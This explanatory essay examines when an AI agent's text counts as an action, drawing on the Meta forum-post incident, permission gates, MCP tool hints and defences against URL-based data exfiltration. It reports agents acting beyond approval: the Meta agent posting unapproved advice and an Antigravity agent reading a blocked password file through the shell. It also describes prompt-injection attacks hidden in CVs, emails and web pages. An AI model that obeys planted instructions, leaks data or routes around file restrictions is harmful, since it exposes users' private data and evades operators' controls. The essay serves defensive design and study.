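# Where an AI system's actions begin and its mere outputs end

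## How a model's text turns into an effect

A language model is a program that generates text. It cannot send a message, spend money or change a file unless other software or a person acts on that text. Companies now connect models to email accounts, databases, payment systems and office forums, and call the combination an AI agent. Actions need permission beforehand and a responsible party afterwards, so somebody has to decide which of the system's outputs are actions and which are just text. Engineers, regulators, journalists and courts draw that line in different places, and some may count an event as an action while others count it as text.

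In March 2026, for example, a software engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent's answer appeared on the forum without the engineer's approval. The colleague followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours Meta employees could open company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta graded the incident SEV1, the second-highest severity on its internal scale.

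The Information, the technology news site that first reported the story, wrote that the agent had triggered the alert "by taking action without approval". But Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, said in The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026): "The agent took no action aside from providing a response to a question." Other outlets were similarly divided. Engadget's headline was *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, while ITPro's was *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Incident databases differ too. The AI Incident Database, which reprints The Verge's article, describes the agent in the incident's title as giving advice. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, describes the agent in its summary as acting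 without approval.

Clayton and The Information mostly agree on the facts but differ over what counts as an action. Clayton conceded that the agent had posted wrong advice, and The Information did not claim that the agent itself had changed anyone's access. For Clayton, an action is a technical change to a system, which excludes posting advice because a human could have posted the same thing. For The Information, it is a step that the employee should have had the chance to approve. Each definition suits the people who use it. The narrow one shifts the fault to the engineer who followed the advice and who, Clayton said, could have avoided the breach by knowing better or checking further, while the wide one makes a better story about a rogue agent. Both leave out details that Engadget relays from The Information's report. Meta's internal review found further, unspecified issues behind the breach,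 and a source knew of no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

### What the model emits and what the harness does

A model works on tokens, whole numbers that stand for pieces of text. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Software converts the user's request and accompanying instructions into tokens, the model generates more tokens, and software converts those back into text. The model only generates tokens. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, does everything else, including feeding it text and carrying out the actions its output specifies.

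The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is structured text that names a function from a list in the prompt and fills in its inputs. In one of Bolin's examples, the function is a command shell and the input is a command to print a file. The harness runs the command, appends the result to the record of the conversation and submits the whole record to the model again. The cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times in one turn, until the model generates a message instead of another call. Because some calls modify files on the user's computer, Bolin puts quotation marks around the agent's "output" and warns that it is not limited to the closing message. Often the main product is the code the agent has written or edited during the turn.

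Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer's application runs most tools, and Anthropic's servers run a few, such as web search. According to the guide, a model can describe actions such as sending an email or updating a record, "but only a tool can perform them". A model can also report an action that didn't happen. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, which explains how to test agents, gives the example of a booking agent that ends with the words "Your flight has been booked". The tester must check the database to see whether a reservation exists.

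Clayton's sentence is hard to defend by this standard. A model cannot post text on a forum by itself, so some kind of harness must have submitted the reply, much as it would submit an email, and sending an email is the first of Anthropic's examples of actions with side effects. The sentence is still right on the narrower point that a person, not the agent, opened up the data.

The loop also carries web pages, emails and tool results into the model's prompt, so anyone who can write to one of those sources can add text to that prompt. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, gives the example of recruitment software that scores CVs, where an applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it.

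David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with an older attack, SQL injection, in which text from a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database handles commands and data differently, and a properly written query guarantees that whatever a visitor types stays data. A language model has no such division. It processes everything in the prompt as tokens and predicts the next one. David C therefore thinks developers may never remove the weakness entirely and should limit the damage instead. If a model can call a tool, they should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to that tool.

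According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), an attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a point where information leaves the system or triggers something. OpenAI's examples of sinks include sending information to a third party and following a link. Neither looks much like an action in Clayton's sense, but OpenAI says it wants to prevent both dangerous actions and transmissions of sensitive information from happening silently.

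### One sentence on four routes

Suppose a shop's customer-service model generates the sentence "Order 4417 qualifies for a full refund, and the receipt is at the address below," followed by a web address. The effect of this text depends on where the harness sends it.

If the sentence goes to a clerk's screen, no money moves until the clerk acts. The clerk may look up the order first or simply pay. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the Meta agent had done its damage without any special access rights: "It just needed a human to trust its output." Kairinos called this a different threat from the one most organisations plan for, since restricting the agent's own access would not prevent it.

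The second route is the software that displays the text. A chat window may turn the address into a link, or fetch the page behind it to draw a preview. Fetching the page sends a request to another computer, including any information in the address, before the clerk has touched anything. OpenAI built a safeguard against this kind of leak, called Safe Url. When it detects that a link would pass information from the conversation to a third party, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the transmission.

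The harness may also hand the sentence to a tool. If the tool sends it as the body of an email, the sentence becomes a promise to a customer. To pay the refund directly, the model would normally generate a separate tool call with an order number and an amount. But some developers write code that searches a model's ordinary prose for a decision. If such a program pays whenever it finds the words "full refund", the sentence triggers a payment even though nobody declared it as a payment order. Anthropic advises against this because a decision that a program extracts from free text should have been a tool call.

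On the fourth route, another model reads the text. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes systems in which agents work in sequence, each taking the previous agent's output as its input. In this case, a second agent with access to the payment system receives the sentence as part of its prompt. For the reason David C gives, nothing guarantees that it will treat the sentence as a report rather than an order. The framework gives a similar example from supply chains, in which a made-up inventory figure at one step leads to excessive or insufficient orders at a later one. A reviewer who looked only at the first agent would find the wrong figure but not the orders that resulted from it.

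The wording is the same on all four routes, so nobody can classify the sentence by reading it. The Meta reply took two of these routes, first through a harness to the forum and then from the forum to a person.

### Three questions in one word

Much of the disagreement about Meta comes from treating three questions as one: whether the output changed anything, whether anyone had authorised it, and who is responsible for it.

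The oldest and broadest usage of the term "agent" comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines an agent in this sense as a function that takes an observation and returns an action, so every output is an action whether or not it alters much. The same glossary gives a narrower sense for language models, in which the surrounding software lets a model "act, not just respond". The OECD's definition of an AI system does not use the term "agent". It lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments". At Meta there were two changes. A reply appeared where colleagues could read it, and later, after a person had acted, a group of employees could see data they should not have seen.

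Whether an action was authorised is independent of this, and of whether the output was correct. IMDA lists erroneous actions, such as booking an appointment on the wrong date, and unauthorised actions, such as skipping a mandatory human approval, as separate risks. The Meta reply was both erroneous and unauthorised. Posting it would still have lacked approval if the advice had been correct. The advice would still have been wrong if it had gone only to the engineer who ran the agent, and that engineer might well have passed it on. So an approval prompt before posting would have prevented the breach only if the engineer had noticed the mistake or decided against posting for some other reason.

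Clayton pointed to the employee who followed the advice as responsible, but one could as easily point to the engineer who ran the agent, or to whoever gave its harness the ability to post. IMDA holds that humans remain accountable however autonomous the agent is, though it warns that accountability can become diffuse when several parties build and run a system. None of these answers depends on whether posting was an action, since a company can be responsible for advice and a person can be responsible for a tool call that software executed.

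A later case at the same company shows how text can cause harm without anyone acting on it. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) draws on internal posts about Muse, a consumer agent that Meta launched in September 2026. Employees reported messages about product orders they had not placed and bank balances that were not theirs. One employee, who used Muse for fishing weather and tides, received two balances in the middle of a routine update and feared they were somebody else's. Reuters calls these incidents "unbidden actions", although many consisted only of text on a phone. If the balances did belong to a stranger, the harm was complete once the employee read them, whereas wrong advice does damage only when someone follows it.

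Three working definitions keep these matters apart:

- An output is whatever a model generates, before anything or anyone responds to it.
- An action is an output that a given scheme treats as doing something, so that permission or responsibility attaches to it.
- An effect is a difference in the world outside the model that would not have occurred without the output.

What counts as an "action" therefore always depends on the scheme being applied, such as a product's permission settings, a regulator's framework or a court's test. IMDA counts a web search as an action, while Clayton did not count a post that colleagues could read. Effects do not vary with the scheme, though they can be hard to establish. Whether the post had an effect depends on whether somebody would otherwise have posted the same advice, not on whether a human could have, as Clayton remarked. An effect can also have several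 causes, so the advice was still a contributor despite the further issues in Meta's internal review. But having an effect cannot be the test for needing permission, because nearly every sentence that someone reads has some effect, and a system that sought approval for each one would be useless.

### What hangs on the classification

Once a scheme counts an output as an action, controls apply to it. The Codex harness begins a session with instructions on when to ask the user's permission for a shell command, and it runs such commands in a sandbox, an enclosure that restricts access to files and the network. The closing message to the user needs no permission. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own guardrails. IMDA recommends human approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a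 payment, and a record of what agents do. Ordinary replies usually get less attention, though David C suggests that developers consider logging a model's full input and output as well as its tool use, so that they can spot an attack early. Whether an output counts as an action can also affect who is blamed for it. Clayton first denied that the agent had acted and then turned to what the engineer should have done.

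A case study in IMDA's framework describes how Dayos, an automation firm based in Singapore, decides how much its agent for internal IT requests can do without human approval. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests on its own, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which a qualified engineer must approve before anything runs. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to security and permissions.

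A tool call that widened access to user data would belong in that last group. At Meta, advice led to a change that widened access, and tiers of this kind don't cover advice. The sequence resembles Dayos's middle tier, in which software proposes and a human decides. But Dayos appoints a qualified engineer to judge the proposal, while at Meta the person who had asked the forum for help had to judge it.

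## Drawing the line at the tool call

Most research on governing agents treats a model's text as information until it causes software to run a tool, and requires permission only at that point. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, say such a scheme can guarantee that an attacker who plants instructions cannot cause forbidden actions, though the attacker may still cause unsafe suggestions. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, compares this with how institutions treat doctors. Nobody supervises a doctor's reasoning, but a prescription for a controlled substance requires a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence.

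Drawing the line at the tool call is attractive mainly for practical reasons. Text can't be withheld once somebody has read it, but a tool call has a name, a set of inputs and a moment at which a program can refuse it. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls that moment the execution boundary and defines it as the last point at which a system can deny a proposed action before it has an external effect.

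### A permission gate, step by step

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a manufacturer's purchasing agent that reads stock levels, compares quotes and places orders of up to 50,000 rupees. In the example, the agent places forty bad orders because it follows an instruction on a supplier's catalogue page. Ordinary access control would allow these orders because the agent has a valid identity and permission both to read the data and to order. A permission gate between the agent and its tools checks each order.

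The model first proposes an order as structured text. Bhattarai and Vu restrict it to a finite list of action types, so it cannot request an undefined action. Wu and colleagues want the gate to check the final order, with the supplier and amount filled in, because approval of an earlier plan may not cover later changes.

The gate then classifies the proposal. In Darapaneni and colleagues' version, it records the type of action (such as reading, drafting, ordering or deleting), the value, the destination, whether the action is reversible and whether the instruction came from the user or from something the agent read. It looks up much of this in a table that people wrote beforehand. Salfeld-Nebgen's gate governs only high-risk actions, and he leaves each organisation to decide which those are.

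Next, an ordinary program compares the proposal with a written policy. Bhattarai and Vu rule out using a language model for this step because a model, unlike a fixed rule, might be swayed by clever text. The program can allow the order, deny it or send it to a person for review. Under Darapaneni and colleagues' policy, the program sends an order that the buyer requested to review, because orders are irreversible, and denies an order that originated on the catalogue page. The purchasing agent can therefore no longer place even a small order without human review. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, warn that a reviewer who faces a large amount of context under time pressure may approve requests without properly checking them.

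A policy can also require outside evidence. In one of Salfeld-Nebgen's examples, an agent must collect signed statements from separate services for testing, code review and security scanning before it can release new software. The gate blocks the release unless it has all three statements, none has expired and each refers to this particular release.

If the gate approves, trusted code makes the actual call. Facts can change between the check and the call, such as when someone revokes a licence, so Wu and colleagues' system checks again when the agent uses the permission. The gate records its decisions, including refusals, along with the agent, the person it was working for, the tool, the source of the instruction and the reasons. Salfeld-Nebgen's log ties each entry to the ones before it, so altering an old entry invalidates everything after it.

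A gate of this kind can only enforce its policy, and some harmful calls will comply with that policy. Bhattarai and Vu concede that a user with permission to send emails can still send harmful ones. A gate that judges each call separately can also miss harm that comes from a combination of permitted steps.

### Three definitions of an action

Darapaneni and colleagues separate output, decision and action. They imagine a state revenue department whose agents handle complaints from citizens. Hidden text in a complaint's attachment asks for a refund of 5,000 rupees, and a model writes "process the refund". That text is information. It becomes a decision when a planning component adopts it as the next step, and an action when a tool runs with credentials that can move money. Each event needs its own control. In a system that passes the model's text straight to the tool as a command, the three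 are a single event, and they say such a system has "no governance at all, whatever its guardrails".

Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, needs a definition for a different purpose, which is to charge an insurance premium on each action before it happens. An insurance contract lists the parts of the outside world that matter, such as ledgers, databases, messages to third parties, legal commitments and security permissions. Call the state of those parts at the next step $s'$. An action $a$ passes the causal half of the test if

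$$P(s' \mid do(a)) \neq P(s' \mid do(\text{nothing}))$$

for at least one listed part. The notation $do(a)$ means that one makes $a$ happen and sees what follows, as in an experiment. The other half of the test concerns reversal. The action counts only if the agent cannot undo the change by itself, freely and at once, within limits of time and cost that the contract sets. Chen's examples include payments, emails, database writes and code deployments. Reasoning and generating tokens do not count.

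Chen compares each action with a safe default, the least committing step that serves the same intention. For sending an email the default is saving a draft, and for paying an invoice it is preparing a payment for approval. The price of an action is

$$c(a) = \rho(\text{loss after } a) - \rho(\text{loss after the default}),$$

where $\rho$ is a measure of risk, and negative prices count as zero. The agent has a budget. If a cautious estimate of the price exceeds what remains, the gate blocks the action, substitutes the default or asks a person. The contract fixes the defaults in advance, since an operator who could choose them later would pick whichever made the action look cheap. Chen also proves that splitting a large payment into ten small ones does not reduce the total charge, as long as all ten fall within one unit of account and past payments affect risk only through their running total.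 An operator could still try to escape by opening new sessions or routing payments through other companies, which the contract has to anticipate.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, treat two actions as equivalent if they have the same effects, even when they use different tools. An agent could leak the same file by email, through a browser or by handing it to another agent, so a rule that covers only the email tool leaves the other routes open. Zheng and Yang require a final check on every route to a protected effect, and show that a single unchecked route defeats the guarantee for that whole class of effects.

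Zheng and Yang tested this on 2,560 generated attack cases, assuming that an attacker already controlled the model's proposals. A defence that only compared tool names with an approved list let the harmful effect through every time. A stronger defence, with a policy gate and a final check, let through 65.6%, and the full system let through none. They wrote both the attacks and the defence and ran no language model, so the result shows that the checks cover the faults they listed. They do not offer it as an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed.

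The definitions disagree about some ordinary cases. Suppose an agent sets a customer's credit limit to the value it already has. Darapaneni and colleagues would call this an action because a tool ran with authority to change the record, but Chen would not, because nothing changed. Zheng and Yang put reaching a forbidden recipient through a browser in the same class as reaching them through the email tool, whereas a gate based on tool names may treat the two as unrelated. Each definition depends on someone listing the tools and their authority, the parts of the world that matter, or the protected effects, so all three miss an effect that nobody thought to list.

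### Whether anyone can undo it

Chen makes reversibility part of the definition of an action. Other schemes count a step as an action whether or not it is reversible, and use reversibility to decide how strictly to treat it. *CASEL* (2026), a method for deciding how an agent should carry out each step, sorts steps into four classes: read, reversible, compensable and irreversible. A later action can make up for a compensable one, as a refund makes up for a mistaken charge. The class determines which ways of executing the step are available, instead of merely adding to a risk score.

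Classifying an action is harder than it looks. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always roll back an agent's own context by cutting off the recent part, but can only partly roll back changes in the world. The paper treats a task's reversibility as a fixed property of its tools, known before work begins. Experiments by Waghmare and Sufi in *Can You Undo It?* (2026) suggest that it isn't fixed. When they tried to recover from changes to files, databases and documents open in a browser, success depended on whether somebody had saved the earlier state, what had changed since and which recovery route they used. A reversible edit may become irreversible once a colleague has built on it.

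Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes of tool calls, with rules based on a call's inputs as well as its name. They identified 29 recorded agent runs in which an attack had led to a harmful action they could trace. A guard built on their classes stopped for approval at that action in all 29 runs, while a guard that only separated reads from writes did so in 18. The added protection seems worth the nine additional approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs.

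Judging an action's severity by whether it can be reversed can be misleading, because restoring a system doesn't undo everything that followed from the change. An agent that opens a confidential folder to the whole company can close it again in a second, but anyone who read the files in between will still know what was in them. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which grades the severity of agents' actions, therefore also considers whether the effect reaches beyond the user's own objects and whether it gives another party standing access.

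### What tools declare about themselves

A gate needs information about what each tool does, and often the only source is the tool's supplier. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, a program called a server offers the tools. The client, which is the application that contains the model, reads their names and descriptions. This information matters more as agents do more. Tools that directly modify external environments rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026, according to Stein's analysis of 177,436 published tools, which *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites.

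Since March 2025, a Model Context Protocol server has been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. The protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* defines the hints and the values clients should assume when one is missing, and a blog post from the project gives examples of what a client might do with each.

| Hint | What it describes | Assumption if missing | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
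| Read-only | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | It may change things | If read-only, skip the confirmation |
| Destructive | Whether its changes can destroy something or only add | They can destroy | If destructive, show a warning first |
| Idempotent | Whether repeating a call has no further effect | Repeating has an effect | If idempotent, retry after a failure |
| Open-world | Whether it deals with outside entities, such as websites | It does | If open-world, examine what comes back for untrusted content |

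A server can falsely mark a tool as read-only when the tool deletes the user's files. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, therefore requires clients to treat such hints about a tool's behavior as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call.

When the hints were still a proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer, another participant in the discussion, argued that clients should ignore hints from untrusted servers. The defaults strengthen this objection. A client should already assume the worst about a tool with no hints, so marking a tool as destructive doesn't change how the client treats it. The only hints that change the client's behaviour are those that make it less careful, and a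 dishonest server would fake those.

The blog post offers several replies. Trust varies between servers, and a company that runs its own has good reason to trust their hints. A policy program can weigh a hint along with other evidence, so the hint needn't be perfect. Many clients also don't follow the cautious defaults strictly, so an honest warning gives them useful information. The post agrees that a hint cannot guarantee anything, and that preventing a tool from leaking data is a job for network controls or a sandbox.

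These replies make a fair case for hints as a convenience between parties that already trust each other. They are weaker for everyone else because, as the post acknowledges, most clients trust a server simply because the user installed it. A person who installs a dishonest server by mistake gets no protection from the distinction.

Even honest servers often provide little information about their tools. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found hints or other annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools. In a larger survey of 98,291 tools from MCP's official registry, *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) found the destructive hint on 65.8%. But most of those tools were also marked read-only, which makes the destructive hint meaningless. The hint was meaningful for only 12.9% of all tools, and only 3.1% were marked as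 able to destroy something. The survey recorded these declarations without calling the tools, so it doesn't show how many were accurate.

Waghmare and Sufi compared the hints with their own draft labels for 481 tools and found that 118 differed. Some of those differences may be errors in the draft labels, so the figure is not an error rate for the hints. A reviewer working with AI assistance later approved 148 ratings, and only 75 matched the drafts. In this sample, people who set out to classify tools carefully still disagreed about half the time. Makers of coding assistants have also had to correct lists of commands that their products wrongly treated as read-only.

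Some disagreement comes from the word "destructive". MCP uses it as the opposite of "additive", so a tool that only sends emails can accurately be labeled non-destructive, since it adds a message and deletes nothing. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), a study of whether anybody asks the user before a dangerous call, counts sending, publishing and paying as destructive because they have effects outside the conversation that are hard to undo. A client that warned only about tools labeled destructive could therefore send an email without warning the user, even if every label were accurate by MCP's definition.

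A fixed hint also cannot describe a tool whose effect depends on its input, such as a command shell, which can list files or erase them. An interest group at the Model Context Protocol project is considering hints that change from one call to the next, along with six proposals for new or modified hints. The original four hints remain for now. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists the July 2026 revisions, includes no change to them.

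### The same wrong advice, three ways

Suppose an engineer asks why a sales dashboard is empty, and the model answers that the fix is to let every employee read the customer database. This advice is wrong and dangerous. The answer might appear in a private chat, the harness might post it to a company forum, or the harness might run a command that makes the change.

None of the three definitions counts the answer in the private chat as an action. For Darapaneni and colleagues, it is an output that no tool has carried out. Zheng and Yang explicitly leave bad recommendations out of scope. The answer also fails Chen's test, but only because the test compares the world one step later, when the engineer has only read a sentence. If the comparison were made a day later, the answer would count, because the engineer would probably have followed the advice and changed who could read the database. Chen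 does measure losses over a longer period, but only for outputs that have already passed the one-step test.

The sources disagree about whether the forum post is an action. Darapaneni and colleagues would count it if the agent used a posting tool with its own credentials. If the harness posts every answer automatically, they would say this collapses output into action, which they warn against. Chen's answer depends on the contract. Colleagues may or may not be third parties, and the post falls outside the definition if the agent can delete it immediately and for free, even though deleting it doesn't undo its effect on people who have read it. Zheng and Yang would count the post, even one made through a browser, if the company had listed forum posts as a protected effect. Under MCP's hints, a posting tool is not read-only but is non-destructive, since it only adds content.

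All three treat the command as an action, though Chen's contract needs careful drafting. An agent that can grant access can usually revoke it, so a loose limit on reversal would exempt the kind of brief exposure that matters. A tool built only to grant access might even be labeled non-destructive under MCP, because it adds a permission and removes nothing. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* would still cover this case, because its test is whether another party gains standing access.

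The harm can be the same whether a case counts as an output or an action. If the engineer follows the advice from the chat, the same employees can read the same customer data as if the agent had run the command. The cases differ in how likely that is and who might prevent it. In the chat, one person can notice the mistake. A forum has more readers who might correct it, but also more who might act on it, as a colleague did at Meta. When the agent runs the command itself, nobody sees the mistake before it takes effect unless a gate stops the command first.

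*Never the Number* (2026), which is about systems whose answers people take as fact, argues that words differ from deeds because a right figure can later contradict a wrong one, while an executed action has already happened. This applies to the chat only until the engineer acts. After that, a correction comes just as late as it would for the command. The tool call is a sensible place for a gate because a program can still refuse the action there, but the presence of a tool call doesn't determine whether an output is dangerous.

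Zheng and Yang insist on covering every route to an effect, which suggests a partial remedy. If the database itself required a second person's approval before anyone widened access, the rule would apply both to the agent and to an engineer who typed the same command on the agent's advice. It would not help with advice that people carry out without software, such as a wrong dose of medicine that a reader measures out at home.

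## Reads that send, change or expose something

Most permission schemes, including those that rely on the Model Context Protocol's read-only hint, restrict reads less than writes. A read is an operation meant to fetch information without changing the source, such as opening a web page or searching a mailbox.

The web has used a similar distinction for decades. Every request in HTTP, the protocol browsers use to ask websites for pages, has a method. GET fetches something, while POST usually submits something, such as a completed form. The HTTP standard, currently RFC 9110, classes GET as "safe", meaning that the client (the program sending the request) does not ask for or expect any change on the server. The server may still change something, for example by logging the visit or charging an advertiser for the click. Because the client did not request these changes, it "cannot be held accountable"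 for them, according to a passage from the previous edition that Rose (2017) quoted on an engineers' mailing list. Rose presumes that the client alone judges whether a request is safe because it cannot know what the server is actually doing.

The word "safe" therefore determines who is responsible if something changes, but it doesn't guarantee that nothing will. A Google product demonstrated this in 2005.

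### Google Web Accelerator

On 4 May 2005, Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program that made browsing seem faster by fetching the pages behind links before the user clicked them. The next day 37signals, which made web applications, found that the accelerator was deleting pages from Backpack, a product the company had launched that week. 37signals' president, Jason Fried (2005), wrote in *Google Web Accelerator* that Google was "essentially clicking every link on the page", including links labelled "delete this". Hicks (2005), in *Google's Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*, reported that a few users also complained of deleted accounts. 37signals blocked the accelerator within half an hour of finding the cause.

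A pop-up question such as "Are you sure you want to delete this?" gave no protection, because its script ran when somebody clicked the link and the accelerator requested the address without a click. Zheng and Yang warn that agents can have similar routes that bypass a check.

Marissa Mayer, Google's director of consumer web products, told Hicks that the accelerator skipped addresses containing a question mark because links that perform an action, such as deleting something, typically have one. She acknowledged that this assumption might be wrong, in which case Google would have to redesign the program.

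Fried conceded that a deletion should technically use a button, which sends a different kind of request than a link does. Programmers who commented on his post argued about how much this mattered. Several thought that any site that deletes things in response to GET is broken. David Heinemeier Hansson, Fried's colleague, replied that under the standard, GET only "SHOULD NOT" do more than retrieve, which allows exceptions for good reasons. Many developers had thought a login page was a good enough reason, since automated programs had never followed links behind one. Another commenter pointed out that Google's Blogger deleted comments through an ordinary link.

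Under the standard, the users were not to blame, since they hadn't asked for a deletion or even clicked, but they still lost their pages.

The standard's reasoning fits AI agents even less well. It assumes that a client requests a page to get the page, so the server is responsible for any other effect. But an agent following an attacker's hidden instructions may request an address only to make the server do something the attacker wants.

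### Four ways a read can have an effect

A server can change something in response to a read, for example by deleting data. The request can also send data out, the returned text can change what the agent does next, and the read can breach someone's privacy or a duty to keep records.

To fetch a page, a client has to send the page's address to the server. After the site's name, the address can contain a path and a list of values, such as search terms or a customer number. Whoever writes the address can put anything there, including a line from a private email, and the site's owner can then read it in the server's log, whatever page comes back and even if the page doesn't exist. If the owner is an attacker, encrypting the connection doesn't help, because the attacker's server is the intended recipient. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) adds that the user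 may never notice, since the request can happen in the background while the model's visible reply contains nothing sensitive. By Chen's definition, a request like this could well count as an action, because it delivers a message to a third party and nobody can take it back.

Information in addresses also leaks without any attacker. InfoQ's *IETF Publishes RFC 10008, Adding the QUERY Method for Safe Requests* (2026) lists among GET's drawbacks that search filters sit in the address and end up in access logs. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) defines a new method, QUERY, that moves the filters into the body of the request. The server still receives them, and the standard classifies QUERY, like GET, as safe. A harness that automatically approved every "safe" method would let an agent send a whole document in the body of a QUERY request.

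The changes a server makes in response to a read are often less drastic than a deletion. Mike Rumble, a web programmer, told Hicks that he could no longer use his Apple email account because the accelerator seemed to keep fetching the sign-out link. A commenter on Fried's post had built systems that lock a record when someone opens it for editing, so fetching in advance would have locked everyone else out. Gruber (2005) complained that the accelerator would ruin websites' visitor statistics by requesting pages nobody went on to read. An agent that opens hundreds of records to answer one question could cause the same trouble.

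The text a read returns matters because it can contain a prompt injection. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT, reported by outside researchers, in which a user asked for research on the day's emails. One email looked like a routine note about a restructuring but contained instructions for the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to an outside system. In testing, the attack worked half the time. OpenAI says filters for hostile text usually miss attacks this well developed, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

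Asking the user for permission to read that email would not have helped, because reading the emails was the task. The danger lay in what the agent could do afterwards, so some systems label what an agent has read and restrict its later steps accordingly. Willison (2026), a software developer who collects cases of this kind on his blog, points out that a tool for opening web pages can both bring in hostile instructions and send private data out. In OpenAI's terms, a tool that looks read-only can be both the source and the sink of the same attack.

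Finally, a read can do harm just by showing something to the wrong person or program, even if nothing changes and nothing leaves the system. Web Accelerator kept copies of pages on Google's servers, and on as many as five sites it showed people pages under other users' names. Mayer told Hicks that this looked worse than it was, because a person who saw such a page was not logged in as the other user and could not do anything in that user's name. Google stopped storing pages from those sites. Like Meta's spokesperson in 2026, Mayer judged harm by what somebody could do, but if a page contained private messages, letting the wrong person see it would already be harmful.

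Agents can also read things that their operators meant to keep from them. By default, Google's programming tool Antigravity blocks its agent from reading certain files, such as those where developers keep passwords. In a November 2025 demonstration that Willison recounts, the file-viewing tools blocked access to one such file, but the agent then read it through the command shell. The restriction applied to particular tools when it should have applied to the file. Google listed data leaks through prompt injection in Antigravity as a known issue that it was working to fix.

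A duty to log is easy to breach in the same way. Suppose a hospital must log every time someone opens a patient's file, and its assistant answers questions from a searchable copy of the files that it made overnight. A nurse asks about a neighbour and learns his diagnosis. Nobody opened the original file, so the log has no entry. The file is unchanged and the information has not left the hospital, but the hospital can no longer find out who has seen the information.

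### Two rules for automatic fetching

OpenAI and Anthropic have each adopted a rule about which addresses their agents may fetch without asking. Both rules deal mainly with private data in the address.

OpenAI's Safe Url safeguard, which the company described in January 2026, relies on an index of public web addresses. A crawler, a program that scans public pages as a search engine does, builds the index without access to users' conversations or accounts. When ChatGPT is about to fetch an address automatically, software checks whether that exact address is in the index and, if so, allows the fetch. Otherwise, the software either prompts the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation. OpenAI reasons that an address that was already on the public web, independently of the conversation, is much less likely to contain that user's private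 data.

OpenAI says this rule guarantees only that the agent will not quietly leak user-specific data through the address itself, not that the page is accurate or free of hostile instructions. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger calls the rule a significant improvement but notes that small amounts of information can still leak through the agent's choice of which indexed addresses to visit.

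Rehberger also worries that some OpenAI developers won't know about the check or won't use it, and he has some reason to. He reported the underlying problem to OpenAI in early 2023 and found little interest in fixing it. Microsoft, whose Bing Chat had the same flaw, applied a fix in May 2023. OpenAI added a first version of its check that December, but left it out of some places, including its Mac and iPhone apps.

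The index rule would probably have prevented the 2005 deletions as well, though OpenAI designed it for another purpose. The delete links were behind a login, where an independent crawler would not have seen them. However, the rule also delays access to harmless addresses that the crawler has not reached, such as those of newly published pages.

According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a guide for developers, Claude may not construct web addresses itself and can fetch only those that have already appeared in the user's messages, results from the developer's own tools, or results from an earlier web search or fetch. When Anthropic launched the tool, Willison (2025) thought this ban on constructed addresses gave the most protection, because common attacks tell the model to gather private data, add it to an address and open the result. The harness enforces the ban, so it holds even when an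 attacker has fooled the model.

The rule has gaps. Willison noted that many applications paste outside material, such as an incoming email, into what the system counts as the user's message, so the rule allows any address in that material. Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, a Chinese edition of the guide from November 2026, warns that if a developer's tool repeats text that Claude wrote, as a tool for running code does when it prints something, any address in that text is allowed by default. Developers can now exclude some or all tools as sources of allowed addresses. In July 2026, a researcher found another gap involving links on pages that Claude had already fetched. Willison reports that Anthropic has closed it, although the November guide for developers still lists earlier fetches among the default sources.

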